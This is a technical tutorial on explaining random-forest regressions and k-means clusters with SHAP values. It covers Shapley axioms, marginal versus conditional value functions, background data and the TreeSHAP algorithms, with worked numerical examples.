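# Explaining random-forest regression and k-means clusters with SHAP values, and how far such explanations can be trusted

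## Random forests, k-means and the Shapley value

SHAP values explain the individual predictions of a statistical model. They split a prediction among the model's input features, which are the columns of the data table. Each feature gets a signed number that shows how far it moved the prediction up or down from a reference level, usually the model's average prediction. The rule for the split comes from cooperative game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Analysts use it on models too large to read directly, such as random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees. Some also use it on the output of k-means, which sorts rows of data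 into groups and doesn't predict a quantity.

### Regression trees and random forests

A regression tree predicts a number through a chain of yes-or-no tests. In a tree that predicts house prices, the first test might be whether the floor area is below 90 square metres. For smaller houses, the next might be whether the building dates from before 1950. The tests continue until the house reaches an end point, or leaf, and the prediction is the average price of the training houses in that leaf. Anyone can trace this path and give it as the reason for the prediction.

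The fitting algorithm picks these tests one at a time. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes the usual criterion, which is to try the possible cuts at each node and keep the one that most reduces the variance of the target. For example, a node might hold four houses that sold for 100, 120, 200 and 220 thousand. Their mean is 160 and their variance is 2,600. A cut between the second and third house leaves two pairs with means of 110 and 210, and the average squared distance of a price from its pair's mean is 100. The cut therefore reduces the variance by 2,500, and the algorithm makes it unless another cut reduces the variance more.

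A tree that keeps cutting until its leaves hold a handful of rows fits the training data closely, but a slightly different sample can produce quite different cuts. To reduce this noise, Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, averaged many deep trees and used two sources of randomness to make them differ. The algorithm grows each tree on its own training set, drawn from the original rows with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about a third not at all. At each node, it considers only a random subset of the features. For regression, the forest's prediction is the plain average of the trees' predictions. According to Biau and Scornet, the widely used R package randomForest grows 500 trees by default, considers a third of the features at each cut and stops cutting at nodes with fewer than five rows.

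The two kinds of randomness do different jobs. As *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains it, depth keeps each tree's approximation error low, averaging over resampled data reduces the noise, and the random choice of features makes the trees less alike. The last part matters because averaging cannot remove a mistake that every tree makes. Breiman put this into an inequality. If the trees are right on average, then

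error of the forest ≤ ρ × average error of a single tree,

where error means expected squared error and ρ is a weighted correlation between the residuals of two randomly grown trees. With ρ at 0.5, the forest has at most half the error of its typical tree. Breiman's experiments on classification, where the trees vote instead of averaging, give an idea of the gain: on a data set of letters of the alphabet the individual trees got 19.8 percent of cases wrong and the forest 3.5 percent.

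Averaging also makes a forest much harder to interpret than a single tree. With 1,000 training rows and at most five rows per leaf, a tree has about 200 leaves or more, and 500 such trees have over 100,000. Each prediction is the mean of 500 leaf values, each reached through a different chain of tests, so no single chain explains it. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". As a first remedy, he suggested shuffling one feature's values among the rows not used to train a tree and recording how much the error rose.

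On a diabetes data set, this shuffling test ranked the second feature far ahead, followed by the eighth and then the sixth. But when Breiman refitted the forest on the second feature alone, the error was 29.7 percent. Adding the eighth reduced it only to 29.4 percent, while adding the sixth instead reduced it to 26.4 percent. The eighth feature contained some of the same information as the second. Such overlap is a problem for every method that divides credit among features, including SHAP. Shuffling also gives only one score per feature for the whole data set, so it cannot explain why the forest valued a particular house at 310,000.

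### K-means

K-means works without a target column. The analyst fixes a number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for k centroids, points in the space of the features, that lie as close as possible to the rows. The quantity it tries to make small is the sum of squared errors:

SSE = Σ (squared distance from row x to its nearest centroid), summed over all rows x.

The squared distance between a row and a centroid is the sum of the squared differences for each feature. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) gives the standard algorithm, which alternates between assigning each row to its nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of the rows assigned to it. Neither step can increase the error, and there are only finitely many ways to assign the rows, so the algorithm eventually stops.

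K-means may not find the best solution. Doing so is computationally intractable in general, and the algorithm stops when neither reassigning rows nor recomputing centroids improves the clustering. Its result depends heavily on the starting centroids, as *Recovering the number of clusters in data sets with noise features* (2016) points out, so two runs on the same data can group the rows differently.

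The clusters k-means finds also depend on the units of the features. In *The impact of neglecting feature scaling in k-means clustering*, Wongoutong (2024) clustered 342 penguins of three species by body mass in grams and three body measurements in millimetres. A difference of 500 grams adds 250,000 to the squared distance between two birds, while a difference of 20 millimetres in flipper length adds only 400, so k-means on the raw data groups the birds almost entirely by weight. The resulting clusters matched the true species with an accuracy of 0.56. After Wongoutong converted every feature to z-scores (subtract the feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation), accuracy rose to 0.96.

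When all the features already shared a unit, scaling generally made little difference, though on the iris dataset z-scores lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.85. So no scaling is right for all data. K-means weights each feature by its numerical spread, so an analyst who rescales the features is deciding how much each one should count.

K-means returns exactly k clusters whether or not the data contain any, which Schubert describes as a false suggestion of success. Choosing the k with the lowest error does not solve this, because adding a centroid on any row that does not already have one always lowers the error. A popular rule of thumb is to plot the error against k and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens. Schubert drew such plots for three well-separated clusters, for a single bell-shaped cloud and for points scattered uniformly, and the curves looked much the same. Every elbow-based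 rule in the comparison failed on the uniform points. Schubert prefers older criteria such as the variance ratio, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, and advises users to ask first whether k-means suits their problem.

A method that explains cluster membership takes the units, the starting points and k as given. It can show which features put a customer in cluster 3 just as readily when that cluster is only an artefact of the units chosen, such as grams and millimetres. Such a method is still useful because, although the assignment rule is simple (a row belongs to the nearest centroid), with thirty features the distance alone does not show which of them determined the assignment.

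### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory starts from a set N of d players and a function v that gives the payoff v(S) any group of them could secure on its own. Such a group S is a coalition. The problem is to divide the total gain, v(N) − v(∅), among the players when each one's usefulness depends on who else is present. Shapley's answer for player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

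where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves player i out, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the amount player i adds on joining S. The first is a weight, and it has a plain reading, which Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, spell out. Imagine the players entering a room one by one. Of the d! possible orders of entry, the weight is the proportion in which exactly the members of S come in first and player i comes next. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what a player adds on entering, over all the orders in which the players could enter.

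With three players, player 1 joins first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. When player 1 joins second, the player already there is player 2 half the time and player 3 the other half. The weights on player 1's contributions to the empty coalition, {2}, {3} and {2, 3} are therefore 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the payoff that satisfies four axioms. Laberge and Pequignot explain the axioms by treating the payoff as a company's profit and the shares as salaries.

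- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the company pays out the whole gain and no more.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Linearity: if the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of the two separate shares, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies every share by it.

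Efficiency follows from the orderings. In any single order of entry, the amounts the players add take the payoff from v(∅) to v(N), so they sum to the total gain, and averaging over orders leaves that sum unchanged. Linearity is less intuitive as a principle of fairness, but it is useful here because a forest is an average of trees. If the same rule defines the payoffs in every tree, the forest's Shapley values are the averages of its trees' Shapley values.

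Applying the formula directly is slow because, with d players, it sums over 2^(d−1) coalitions for each player, which is more than 500 million when d is 30. Much faster algorithms exist for tree models.

### Turning a prediction into a game

To explain a model's prediction for one row of data, Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players. The payoff v(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the features in S are known. With no feature known, that is the average prediction, or base value. With all of them known it is the prediction itself. The Shapley values of this game are the SHAP values, and the efficiency axiom turns into a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

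prediction = base value + sum of the SHAP values of all features.

Suppose a forest's average predicted house price is 250,000 and it predicts 310,000 for one house. The SHAP values might be +45,000 for floor area, +30,000 for location and −15,000 for age. They sum to +60,000, the difference between that house's prediction and the average, and are in the same unit as the price.

A random forest cannot take a row with missing values, so computing SHAP values requires a rule for what the model's output should be when only some features are known. This rule is the value function, and different choices of it can give different SHAP values for the same prediction.

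Researchers had used Shapley's formula on statistical models before 2017. Lundberg and Lee list three such methods, one of which refits the model on every subset of the features. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature. One of the six is LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee then proved that only one explanation of this form has three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's credit does not go down.

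The uniqueness of Shapley values is a strong selling point, but it is easy to overstate, because the proof holds only for a given way of handling missing features. With a different way of handling them, the theorem gives another set of values, which is also unique.

### Fever and cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) includes a tree small enough to work through by hand. It predicts a patient's risk from two symptoms, fever and cough. Patients with both get a score of 80, all others get practically 0, and a quarter of the patients fall in each of the four leaves. The average output, which is the base value, is therefore 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the remaining 60 points must be divided between fever and cough.

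If only the fever is known, the patient is equally likely to have a cough or not, and the expected output is halfway between 0 and 80, or 40. The same goes for the cough alone. Two features have two possible orderings:

| | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough first, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

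The two symptoms play identical roles in the model, so symmetry requires that they receive equal values. Local accuracy also holds, since 20 + 30 + 30 = 80.

An older method for trees, which Ando Saabas described in 2014, gives a different answer. It follows the patient down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature tested at that point. This tree tests fever first, which raises the average from 20 to 40, and then cough, which raises it from 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, liken this to using a single ordering, the order in the decision path. This corresponds to the first row of the table alone. The credits add up to the correct total, but each feature's share depends on where the fitting algorithm placed the tests.

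The older method can give a feature less credit when the model changes to rely on it more. Lundberg and colleagues add 10 points to the score of every patient with a cough, so that a patient with both symptoms now scores 90 and the average score is 25. Cough is now more important, so the new tree tests it first. Under the older method, its credit falls from 40 to 25, the rise in the average score at the first test, while fever gets 40. Averaging over both orderings gives cough 35 and fever 30. The SHAP value for cough has risen with its influence, as consistency requires.

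Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. Most often, people split the points evenly. Fewer gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the older method does. This is mild support at best, because the sample is small and the two features are interchangeable in this tree, so most fair-minded rules would split the points evenly. The argument from consistency is stronger than the survey.

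### Post-hoc and interpretable by design

SHAP values are a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the model has been trained and does not change the model. Breiman's shuffling test is also post-hoc. An interpretable-by-design model, which some writers call ante-hoc, is one whose structure a person can read, such as a short tree or a sum of curves with one curve for each feature. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". This applies to the fever-and-cough tree, since a reader can see everything it does from its four leaves. A person cannot read a forest of 500 deep trees this way, so an analyst must either explain the forest after training or fit a different model.

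## Deciding what a missing feature means

Shapley values are unique only for a given value function, so an analyst who explains a forest with SHAP values has to choose that function first. Two analysts who fill in missing features differently can each cite the uniqueness theorem for their results. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) listed versions of the Shapley value from the literature and concluded that their variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

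The versions can disagree widely even on a trivial model. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagine a moving company whose model scores every man 1 and every woman 0, regardless of lifting ability. Nine in ten applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, one published method attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting. Two others attribute nothing to lifting and either 0.10 or 0.50 to sex. None of these differences comes from approximation error. An auditor who saw only the first result would conclude that the model relies equally on lifting and sex.

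### Three value functions

Let f be the model, x the row to explain, S the set of known features and M the set of missing ones. Most of the debate concerns three definitions of v(S).

- Single-baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, r_M). The missing features take their values from one reference row r.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_M)]. The missing features take their values from each background row in turn, and v(S) is the model's average output over these hybrid rows.
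- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Here v(S) is the model's average output over rows that share the known values of x.

Suppose x is a flat of 40 square metres and only the floor area is known. Under the single-baseline rule, the forest predicts the price of a 40-square-metre home with the bedrooms, location and age of one chosen house. The marginal rule repeats this for every house in the background data and averages the predictions to get v(S). The conditional rule averages the forest's predictions for real homes of about 40 square metres, most of which have one bedroom. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational".

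Merrick and Taly proved that marginal SHAP values are averages of single-baseline values, so the values computed against 200 background rows equal the average of 200 sets of values, each computed against one row. This follows from the linearity axiom, and *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the same decomposition. The conditional rule has no such decomposition, because the rows it averages over change with the coalition.

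Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent, since knowing the floor area then reveals nothing about the bedrooms. When features are dependent, the two rules generally produce different SHAP values, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The single-baseline rule matches them only if the features are independent and, in addition, the model is linear and the reference row consists of the feature means. A forest is not linear, so its prediction for an average row usually differs from its average prediction.

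An author who reports SHAP values may have used either rule. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then assumed that features are independent to make the computation feasible, which in effect replaced the conditional rule with the marginal one. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), they later adopted the marginal rule for its causal interpretation, and the most common software packages use it. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

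### A copied feature

The difference is easiest to see with two sensors on the same machine that always show the same reading. The model returns the first reading, x1, and ignores the second, x2. The average reading is 50, and both sensors read 80 in the case to explain.

| Known features | v(S), marginal rule | v(S), conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| x1 only | 80 | 80 |
| x2 only | 50 | 80 |
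| x1 and x2 | 80 | 80 |

The rules differ only when x2 alone is known. The marginal rule then fills in x1 from the background rows, and the average output stays at 50. The conditional rule uses only the rows where x2 is 80. In those rows x1 is also 80, so the output is 80.

Under the marginal rule, x1 adds 30 whether it comes first or second, and x2 never adds anything, so their SHAP values are 30 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever sensor comes first adds 30 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orderings gives each a SHAP value of 15.

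Both answers are correct, but they fit different questions. An engineer who wants to know how disconnecting or tampering with a sensor would affect the output needs 30 and 0, because tampering with the second sensor changes nothing. The better answer for someone who wants to know how informative each reading is about the output is 15 and 15, since either reading alone is enough to predict it.

A random forest trained on both columns would use x1 for some of its cuts and x2 for others, so the marginal rule would credit both sensors. Computing that credit would require evaluating the forest on rows where one sensor shows 80 and the other 50, which never happens on the real machine.

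### The causal argument for the marginal rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as the true floor area of a flat, from the number that someone enters into the model. The true features may influence one another in all sorts of ways. The numbers entered are simply the causes of the output. To measure the effect of some of these numbers, one sets them to the values of interest and leaves the others with the joint distribution they already had. In the notation that Judea Pearl introduced for interventions,

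E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_M)],

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditioning on the known features also shifts the distribution of the missing ones, so a known feature can receive credit for the work of another input. An attraction of this argument is that it requires no causal knowledge about flats or machines, only the fact that inputs determine outputs.

The numerical evidence from Janzing and colleagues is weaker than their argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. In 1,000 runs on smartphone sensor data, the marginal values came closer to this standard than the conditional ones. For a linear model, however, the marginal rule gives exactly that product, so the test assumes that the marginal rule is correct.

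Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to the conditional rule. Suppose an analyst estimates the conditional averages from the training rows that match the case exactly. If each of the case's values occurs only once in the data, as is common with continuous measurements, knowing any one feature identifies the case. The first feature in an ordering then gets all the credit, so after averaging over the orderings every feature has the same SHAP value, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model that used three of ten features to data from 442 diabetes patients. The conditional rule also gave credit to the seven unused features, and a tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten SHAP values equal. Treating nearby values as matches reduces the problem, but the SHAP values then depend on how close values must be to count as a match.

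### Impossible rows and redundant columns

The hybrid rows are the main weakness of the marginal rule. To price the flat when only its floor area is known, the rule puts 40 square metres into every background row, including those of six-bedroom houses, although the training data contain no six-bedroom home of that size. The forest still returns a price, because every row ends up in some leaf, and that price enters the SHAP values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker case, in which a third feature is the product of the first two. When the first two are known and the third is drawn from the background, it will almost never equal their product. The model's output on such a row depends on how it extrapolates, and may have little to do with what it learned from real data. Kumar and colleagues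 also cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on artificial ones, so that the models' explanations look fair.

Kumar and colleagues find the conditional rule no safer. An exact calculation requires the distribution of the missing features for every possible coalition. The results also depend on which columns the analyst lists. Suppose feature A adds 10 points on its own and 40 once B is known, while B adds 20 on its own and 50 once A is known. The SHAP values are 25 for A and 35 for B. If the analyst adds a column C that duplicates B, then by Kumar and colleagues' formulas A rises to 30, while B and C get 15 each. A now ranks above B, although the predictions have not changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore differ only because they list different columns.

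Supporters of the conditional rule consider the impossible rows the more serious problem. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another, because they rely on feature combinations for which the model's output has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that the single-baseline and marginal rules give too much weight to the algebra of the model and too little to the statistics of the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) attributes to Aas, Jullum and others the argument that only the conditional rule is consistent with the axioms of probability. This is persuasive if v(S) is meant to be the expected output after learning the values in S. Janzing and colleagues want v(S) to be the output after someone sets those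 values, and conditioning is the wrong operation for that.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested the two rules on two tasks and concluded that the choice between them depends on the application.

The first task used a logistic regression trained on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP value, and up to ten were moved to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal values measure exactly what happens when a feature moves to its average. The result still shows that applicants would reduce their predicted risk by less if they followed the conditional ranking, which can direct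 them towards features the model does not use. With either ranking, a lower predicted risk does not mean that the applicant has become more likely to repay.

For the second task, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. A biologist looking for genes to test cares about the process behind the data, so would rather see credit spread over a correlated group than concentrated on the gene that the Lasso happened to keep.

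But Chen and colleagues found a faster way to spread the credit among correlated features. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that shares its weights among such features, and marginal values then did about as well as conditional values had done with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. They did not test forests, but a forest probably resembles the Elastic Net more than the Lasso in this respect, because the random choice of features at each node forces it to spread its splits among correlated columns.

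The conditional rule can also help detect proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, it received credit under the conditional rule because it correlates with the others. That credit is misleading about which inputs the model uses, but it is helpful to an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed a sensitive feature its developers left out.

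### Proposals that bring in more knowledge

Several proposals try to avoid the dilemma by using knowledge about how the features relate. *Asymmetric* Shapley values, which *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies to genetic data, use only orderings in which a cause enters before its effects. In the two-sensor example, the conditional rule then gives all 30 points to whichever input causes the other, even if that is x2, which the model ignores. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orderings but replaces conditioning with interventions in the real world. In its linear examples, the result equals the marginal values when two features are related only through a common cause.

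*RelShap* (2026) deals with columns computed from other columns, such as a building's age computed from its year of construction. When the source column is known, the method computes the derived column from it instead of drawing a value from the background data. In a linear example with two features, this moves half of the derived feature's marginal credit to its source. Analysts often know these relations already because they created the columns, so the method needs less information than one that requires a full causal graph.

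Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, criticise conditioning from another direction. They imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise the reading:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 130 after 25 grams of carbohydrates suggests diabetes, because a healthy patient would average 95. After 100 grams it does not, because a healthy patient would average 125. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to be diabetic, and Shapley values based on conditioning give a large breakfast a negative contribution to diabetes risk. Statisticians call this collider bias. Martin and Haufe remove it by intervening on the other features instead of observing them, which reduces the contribution of breakfast to zero.

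The method requires a known causal graph and becomes slow with many features. It also explains diabetes rather than a model. A good diabetes model should give a lower estimate for a higher carbohydrate value when the glucose reading is the same, so a negative SHAP value for breakfast can describe the model accurately.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses models pretrained on tabular data to make the conditional rule easier to estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that existing packages don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance scores, and aims to provide them.

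Better estimates may not lead to better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight value functions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None made participants' decisions more accurate than no explanation did, but several made participants more confident. With conditional values, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation. With marginal values, the ratio was 1.11, which is within the margin of error. The models were logistic regressions and boosted trees, and boosted trees are closely related to random forests.

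The marginal rule is the sensible default for explaining a random forest, because the aim is to explain the forest itself. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the standard software for trees, also default to this rule. An older variant uses the row counts stored in the trees and in general estimates neither rule. The main precaution is to look for strongly dependent columns first. An analyst can delete exact duplicates before training and treat other dependent columns as a single player. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) describes this grouping as a bridge between the two rules. If the two sensors form one player, they are always known or missing together, so no impossible row arises and both rules give the pair 30.

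### Choosing the background data

The marginal rule still needs background rows to fill in the missing features. These rows also set the base value, so they determine which difference the SHAP values explain. For the house in the earlier example, the forest's predicted price is 310,000. If the background is the whole sample, with an average of 250,000, the SHAP values explain why the prediction is 60,000 above average. If the background consists of houses in the same district, with an average of 300,000, the values explain a difference of only 10,000, and location gets exactly zero because it is the same in every background row. If the background is a single neighbouring house with a predicted price of 330,000, the values add up to −20,000.

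Merrick and Taly recommend putting the question into words first and then selecting the rows that match it. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, not with the whole class. They illustrate the point with a high-income loan applicant whom a default model rejected with a risk score of 0.28:

| | Background: all applicants | Background: accepted applicants |
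|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

This rejected applicant's credit score, income and debts are all worse than those of the people who got a loan. The three features seem irrelevant when the comparison is with all applicants, because most of them were rejected too.

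A single reference case gives the most specific contrast and lets the analyst hold some features fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant may want to hear only about things that can change. If the reference row has the same age as the applicant, age receives no credit. However, someone has to justify the choice of that row. A row of column averages can describe a house with 2.4 bedrooms, which is not a realistic alternative, even if the averages look neutral. Kumar and colleagues observe a similar problem with the average prediction over the whole sample. There may be no case for which the model predicts that value, so nobody would have expected it.

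A broad background can also hide large effects. When Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour, the hour of the day had an average contribution of only 3, because positive and negative contributions cancelled out. Yet it had the largest contribution of any feature in more than 60 percent of the comparisons with single reference rows. To address this, they ran k-means on the contributions from the individual comparisons and reported an average for each cluster. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, capital gains contributed −0.03 on average, but −0.70 in comparison with one cluster. That cluster held 4.4 percent of the reference rows and consisted of people whose large capital gains had given them very high scores.

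Some analysts also use k-means to save computing time, by compressing a large background dataset into a few weighted cluster centres. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the quantity being estimated, because the centres have a different distribution from the original rows. A random sample of rows still estimates the original quantity, although the SHAP values vary somewhat from sample to sample.

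A chart of SHAP values doesn't show the value function or the background, so the analyst has to state both. Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for such disclosure, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which concerns models of physical systems, also advises reporting the baseline with the results. For the house, one line under the chart is enough: "marginal SHAP values, compared with all houses in the same district".

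## Computing SHAP values for a random-forest regressor

Shapley's formula determines the SHAP values once the analyst has fixed the value function and the background rows. Summing over every coalition is too slow unless the table has few features, and with 100 background rows each coalition also requires 100 forest predictions. TreeSHAP is a family of much faster algorithms that use the fact that a tree has a limited number of leaves and each leaf depends on only some of the features. Its two main versions, path-dependent and interventional, treat missing features differently and can give different SHAP values for the same forest.

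### From the forest to a single leaf

By the linearity axiom, a forest's SHAP values and base value are the averages of its trees' values, so an algorithm can process the trees one at a time. Laberge and Pequignot apply linearity again inside each tree. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where a leaf adds its value if the row lands there and zero otherwise. Each leaf can therefore be treated as a separate game, and a feature's SHAP value in the tree is the sum of its credits from all the leaves. Only the features tested on the path to a leaf can affect whether a row lands there, so by the dummy axiom all other features get zero credit in that leaf's game. A path with six tests involves at most six features and 64 coalitions, even if the table has 30 columns.

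### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. Each node of a fitted tree stores the number of training rows that reached it, and the algorithm uses these counts to average over missing features. Let G(j) be the output from node j downwards and r_j the number of training rows at that node. To find v(S) for one tree, the algorithm starts at the root and applies three rules.

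- If j is a leaf, G(j) is the leaf's value.
- If node j tests a feature in S, G(j) equals G of the branch that the case takes.
- If node j tests a missing feature, G(j) = (r_left / r_j) × G(left) + (r_right / r_j) × G(right).

The value at the root is v(S). In the fever-and-cough tree, when only the fever is known, the algorithm follows the fever branch and then adds half of 80 and half of 0, which gives 40.

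Repeating this for every coalition takes O(TL2^M) time, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and M is the number of features. For 500 trees with 200 leaves each and 30 features, that is about 10^14 steps per prediction. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to compute the same values in O(TLD²) time, where D is the maximum depth of any tree. With a depth of 15, the number of steps falls to 22.5 million. They reported that a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

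The saving comes from treating coalitions of the same size together. Consider a single leaf with value v. For each feature j on its path, let z_j be the share of training rows that continue towards the leaf at the tests on j. If the path tests j more than once, z_j is the product of the shares. Let o_j be 1 if the case passes all the tests on j, and 0 if it fails any of them. The leaf then adds

v × (product of o_j over the known features) × (product of z_j over the missing ones)

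to the value of a coalition. When feature i joins, its factor changes from z_i to o_i and the other factors stay the same. Its credit from this leaf is therefore v × (o_i − z_i) times a weighted sum over the coalitions of the other features.

Suppose a leaf predicts 300 thousand and the path to it tests floor area, age and location. The house being explained passes the tests on floor area and location but fails the one on age, so it lands in a different leaf.

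| Feature | z | o | Credit from this leaf (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 0.5 | 1 | +14 |
| Age | 0.4 | 0 | −58 |
| Location | 0.2 | 1 | +32 |

For floor area, the other two features can form four coalitions. With neither known, the product of their factors is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With only age known it is 0 × 0.2 = 0, with only location known it is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and with both known it is 0. For three players, the Shapley weight is 1/3 for a coalition of zero or two features and 1/6 for a coalition of one, so the weighted sum is 0.08/3 + 0.4/6 = 0.0933. Multiplying by 300 × (1 − 0.5) gives 14.

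The three credits add up to −12, as they should, because the leaf adds 300 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 12 to the base value and nothing to this house's prediction. Leaves that a house never reaches therefore contribute to its explanation.

The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size, so the algorithm needs only one total per size. Ten features, for example, form 1,024 coalitions of only 11 different sizes. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm goes down the tree once, carrying a list of these totals. The EXTEND step updates the list when the path tests a new feature. The UNWIND step removes a feature, either because the path tests it again or because the algorithm has reached a leaf and needs the totals for the other features. Removing one feature takes at most about D operations, and a leaf has at most D features on its path, which explains the D² in the running time. The shortcut adds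 no approximation beyond the one already in the row counts.

### Interventional TreeSHAP

Interventional TreeSHAP computes SHAP values under the marginal rule by comparing the case with each background row in turn and averaging the results.

Suppose the case being explained is one house and the background row is another. The algorithm sends both down the tree and follows a single branch as long as they go the same way, because any mixture of the two would go that way too. If a test on floor area separates them, the algorithm explores both branches and records which house's floor area a mixture must have to reach each one. If a later test on floor area would separate them again, the algorithm follows only the branch that the recorded house would take, since a mixture can have only one floor area.

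At the end of each path is a leaf that some mixture of the two rows can reach. Let v be its value, a the number of features that must come from the case, and b the number that must come from the background row. Laberge and Pequignot prove that the credits from this leaf are

+v × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! for each feature that must come from the case,

−v × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! for each feature that must come from the background row,

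and zero for all other features. Software can calculate the factorial terms in advance, so no coalition needs to be enumerated at all.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give an example with a leaf of value 4, whose path requires age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The person whose prediction is being explained is 35, with sugar of 60 and cholesterol of 200. The background row has an age of 60, sugar of 80 and cholesterol of 180. A mixture of the two reaches the leaf only if it takes age from the person and sugar from the background row, so a = 1 and b = 1. Cholesterol makes no difference because both values pass. Age therefore gets +2, sugar gets −2 and cholesterol gets 0.

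The credits from this leaf cancel, as do those from every leaf that requires features from both rows. The only leaves whose credits don't cancel are the one the case reaches, with a total of +v, and the one the background row reaches, with a total of −v. If both rows land in the same leaf, no feature gets credit from it. For one background row, the SHAP values therefore add up to the difference between the two predictions. Averaged over all background rows, they add up to the prediction minus the base value.

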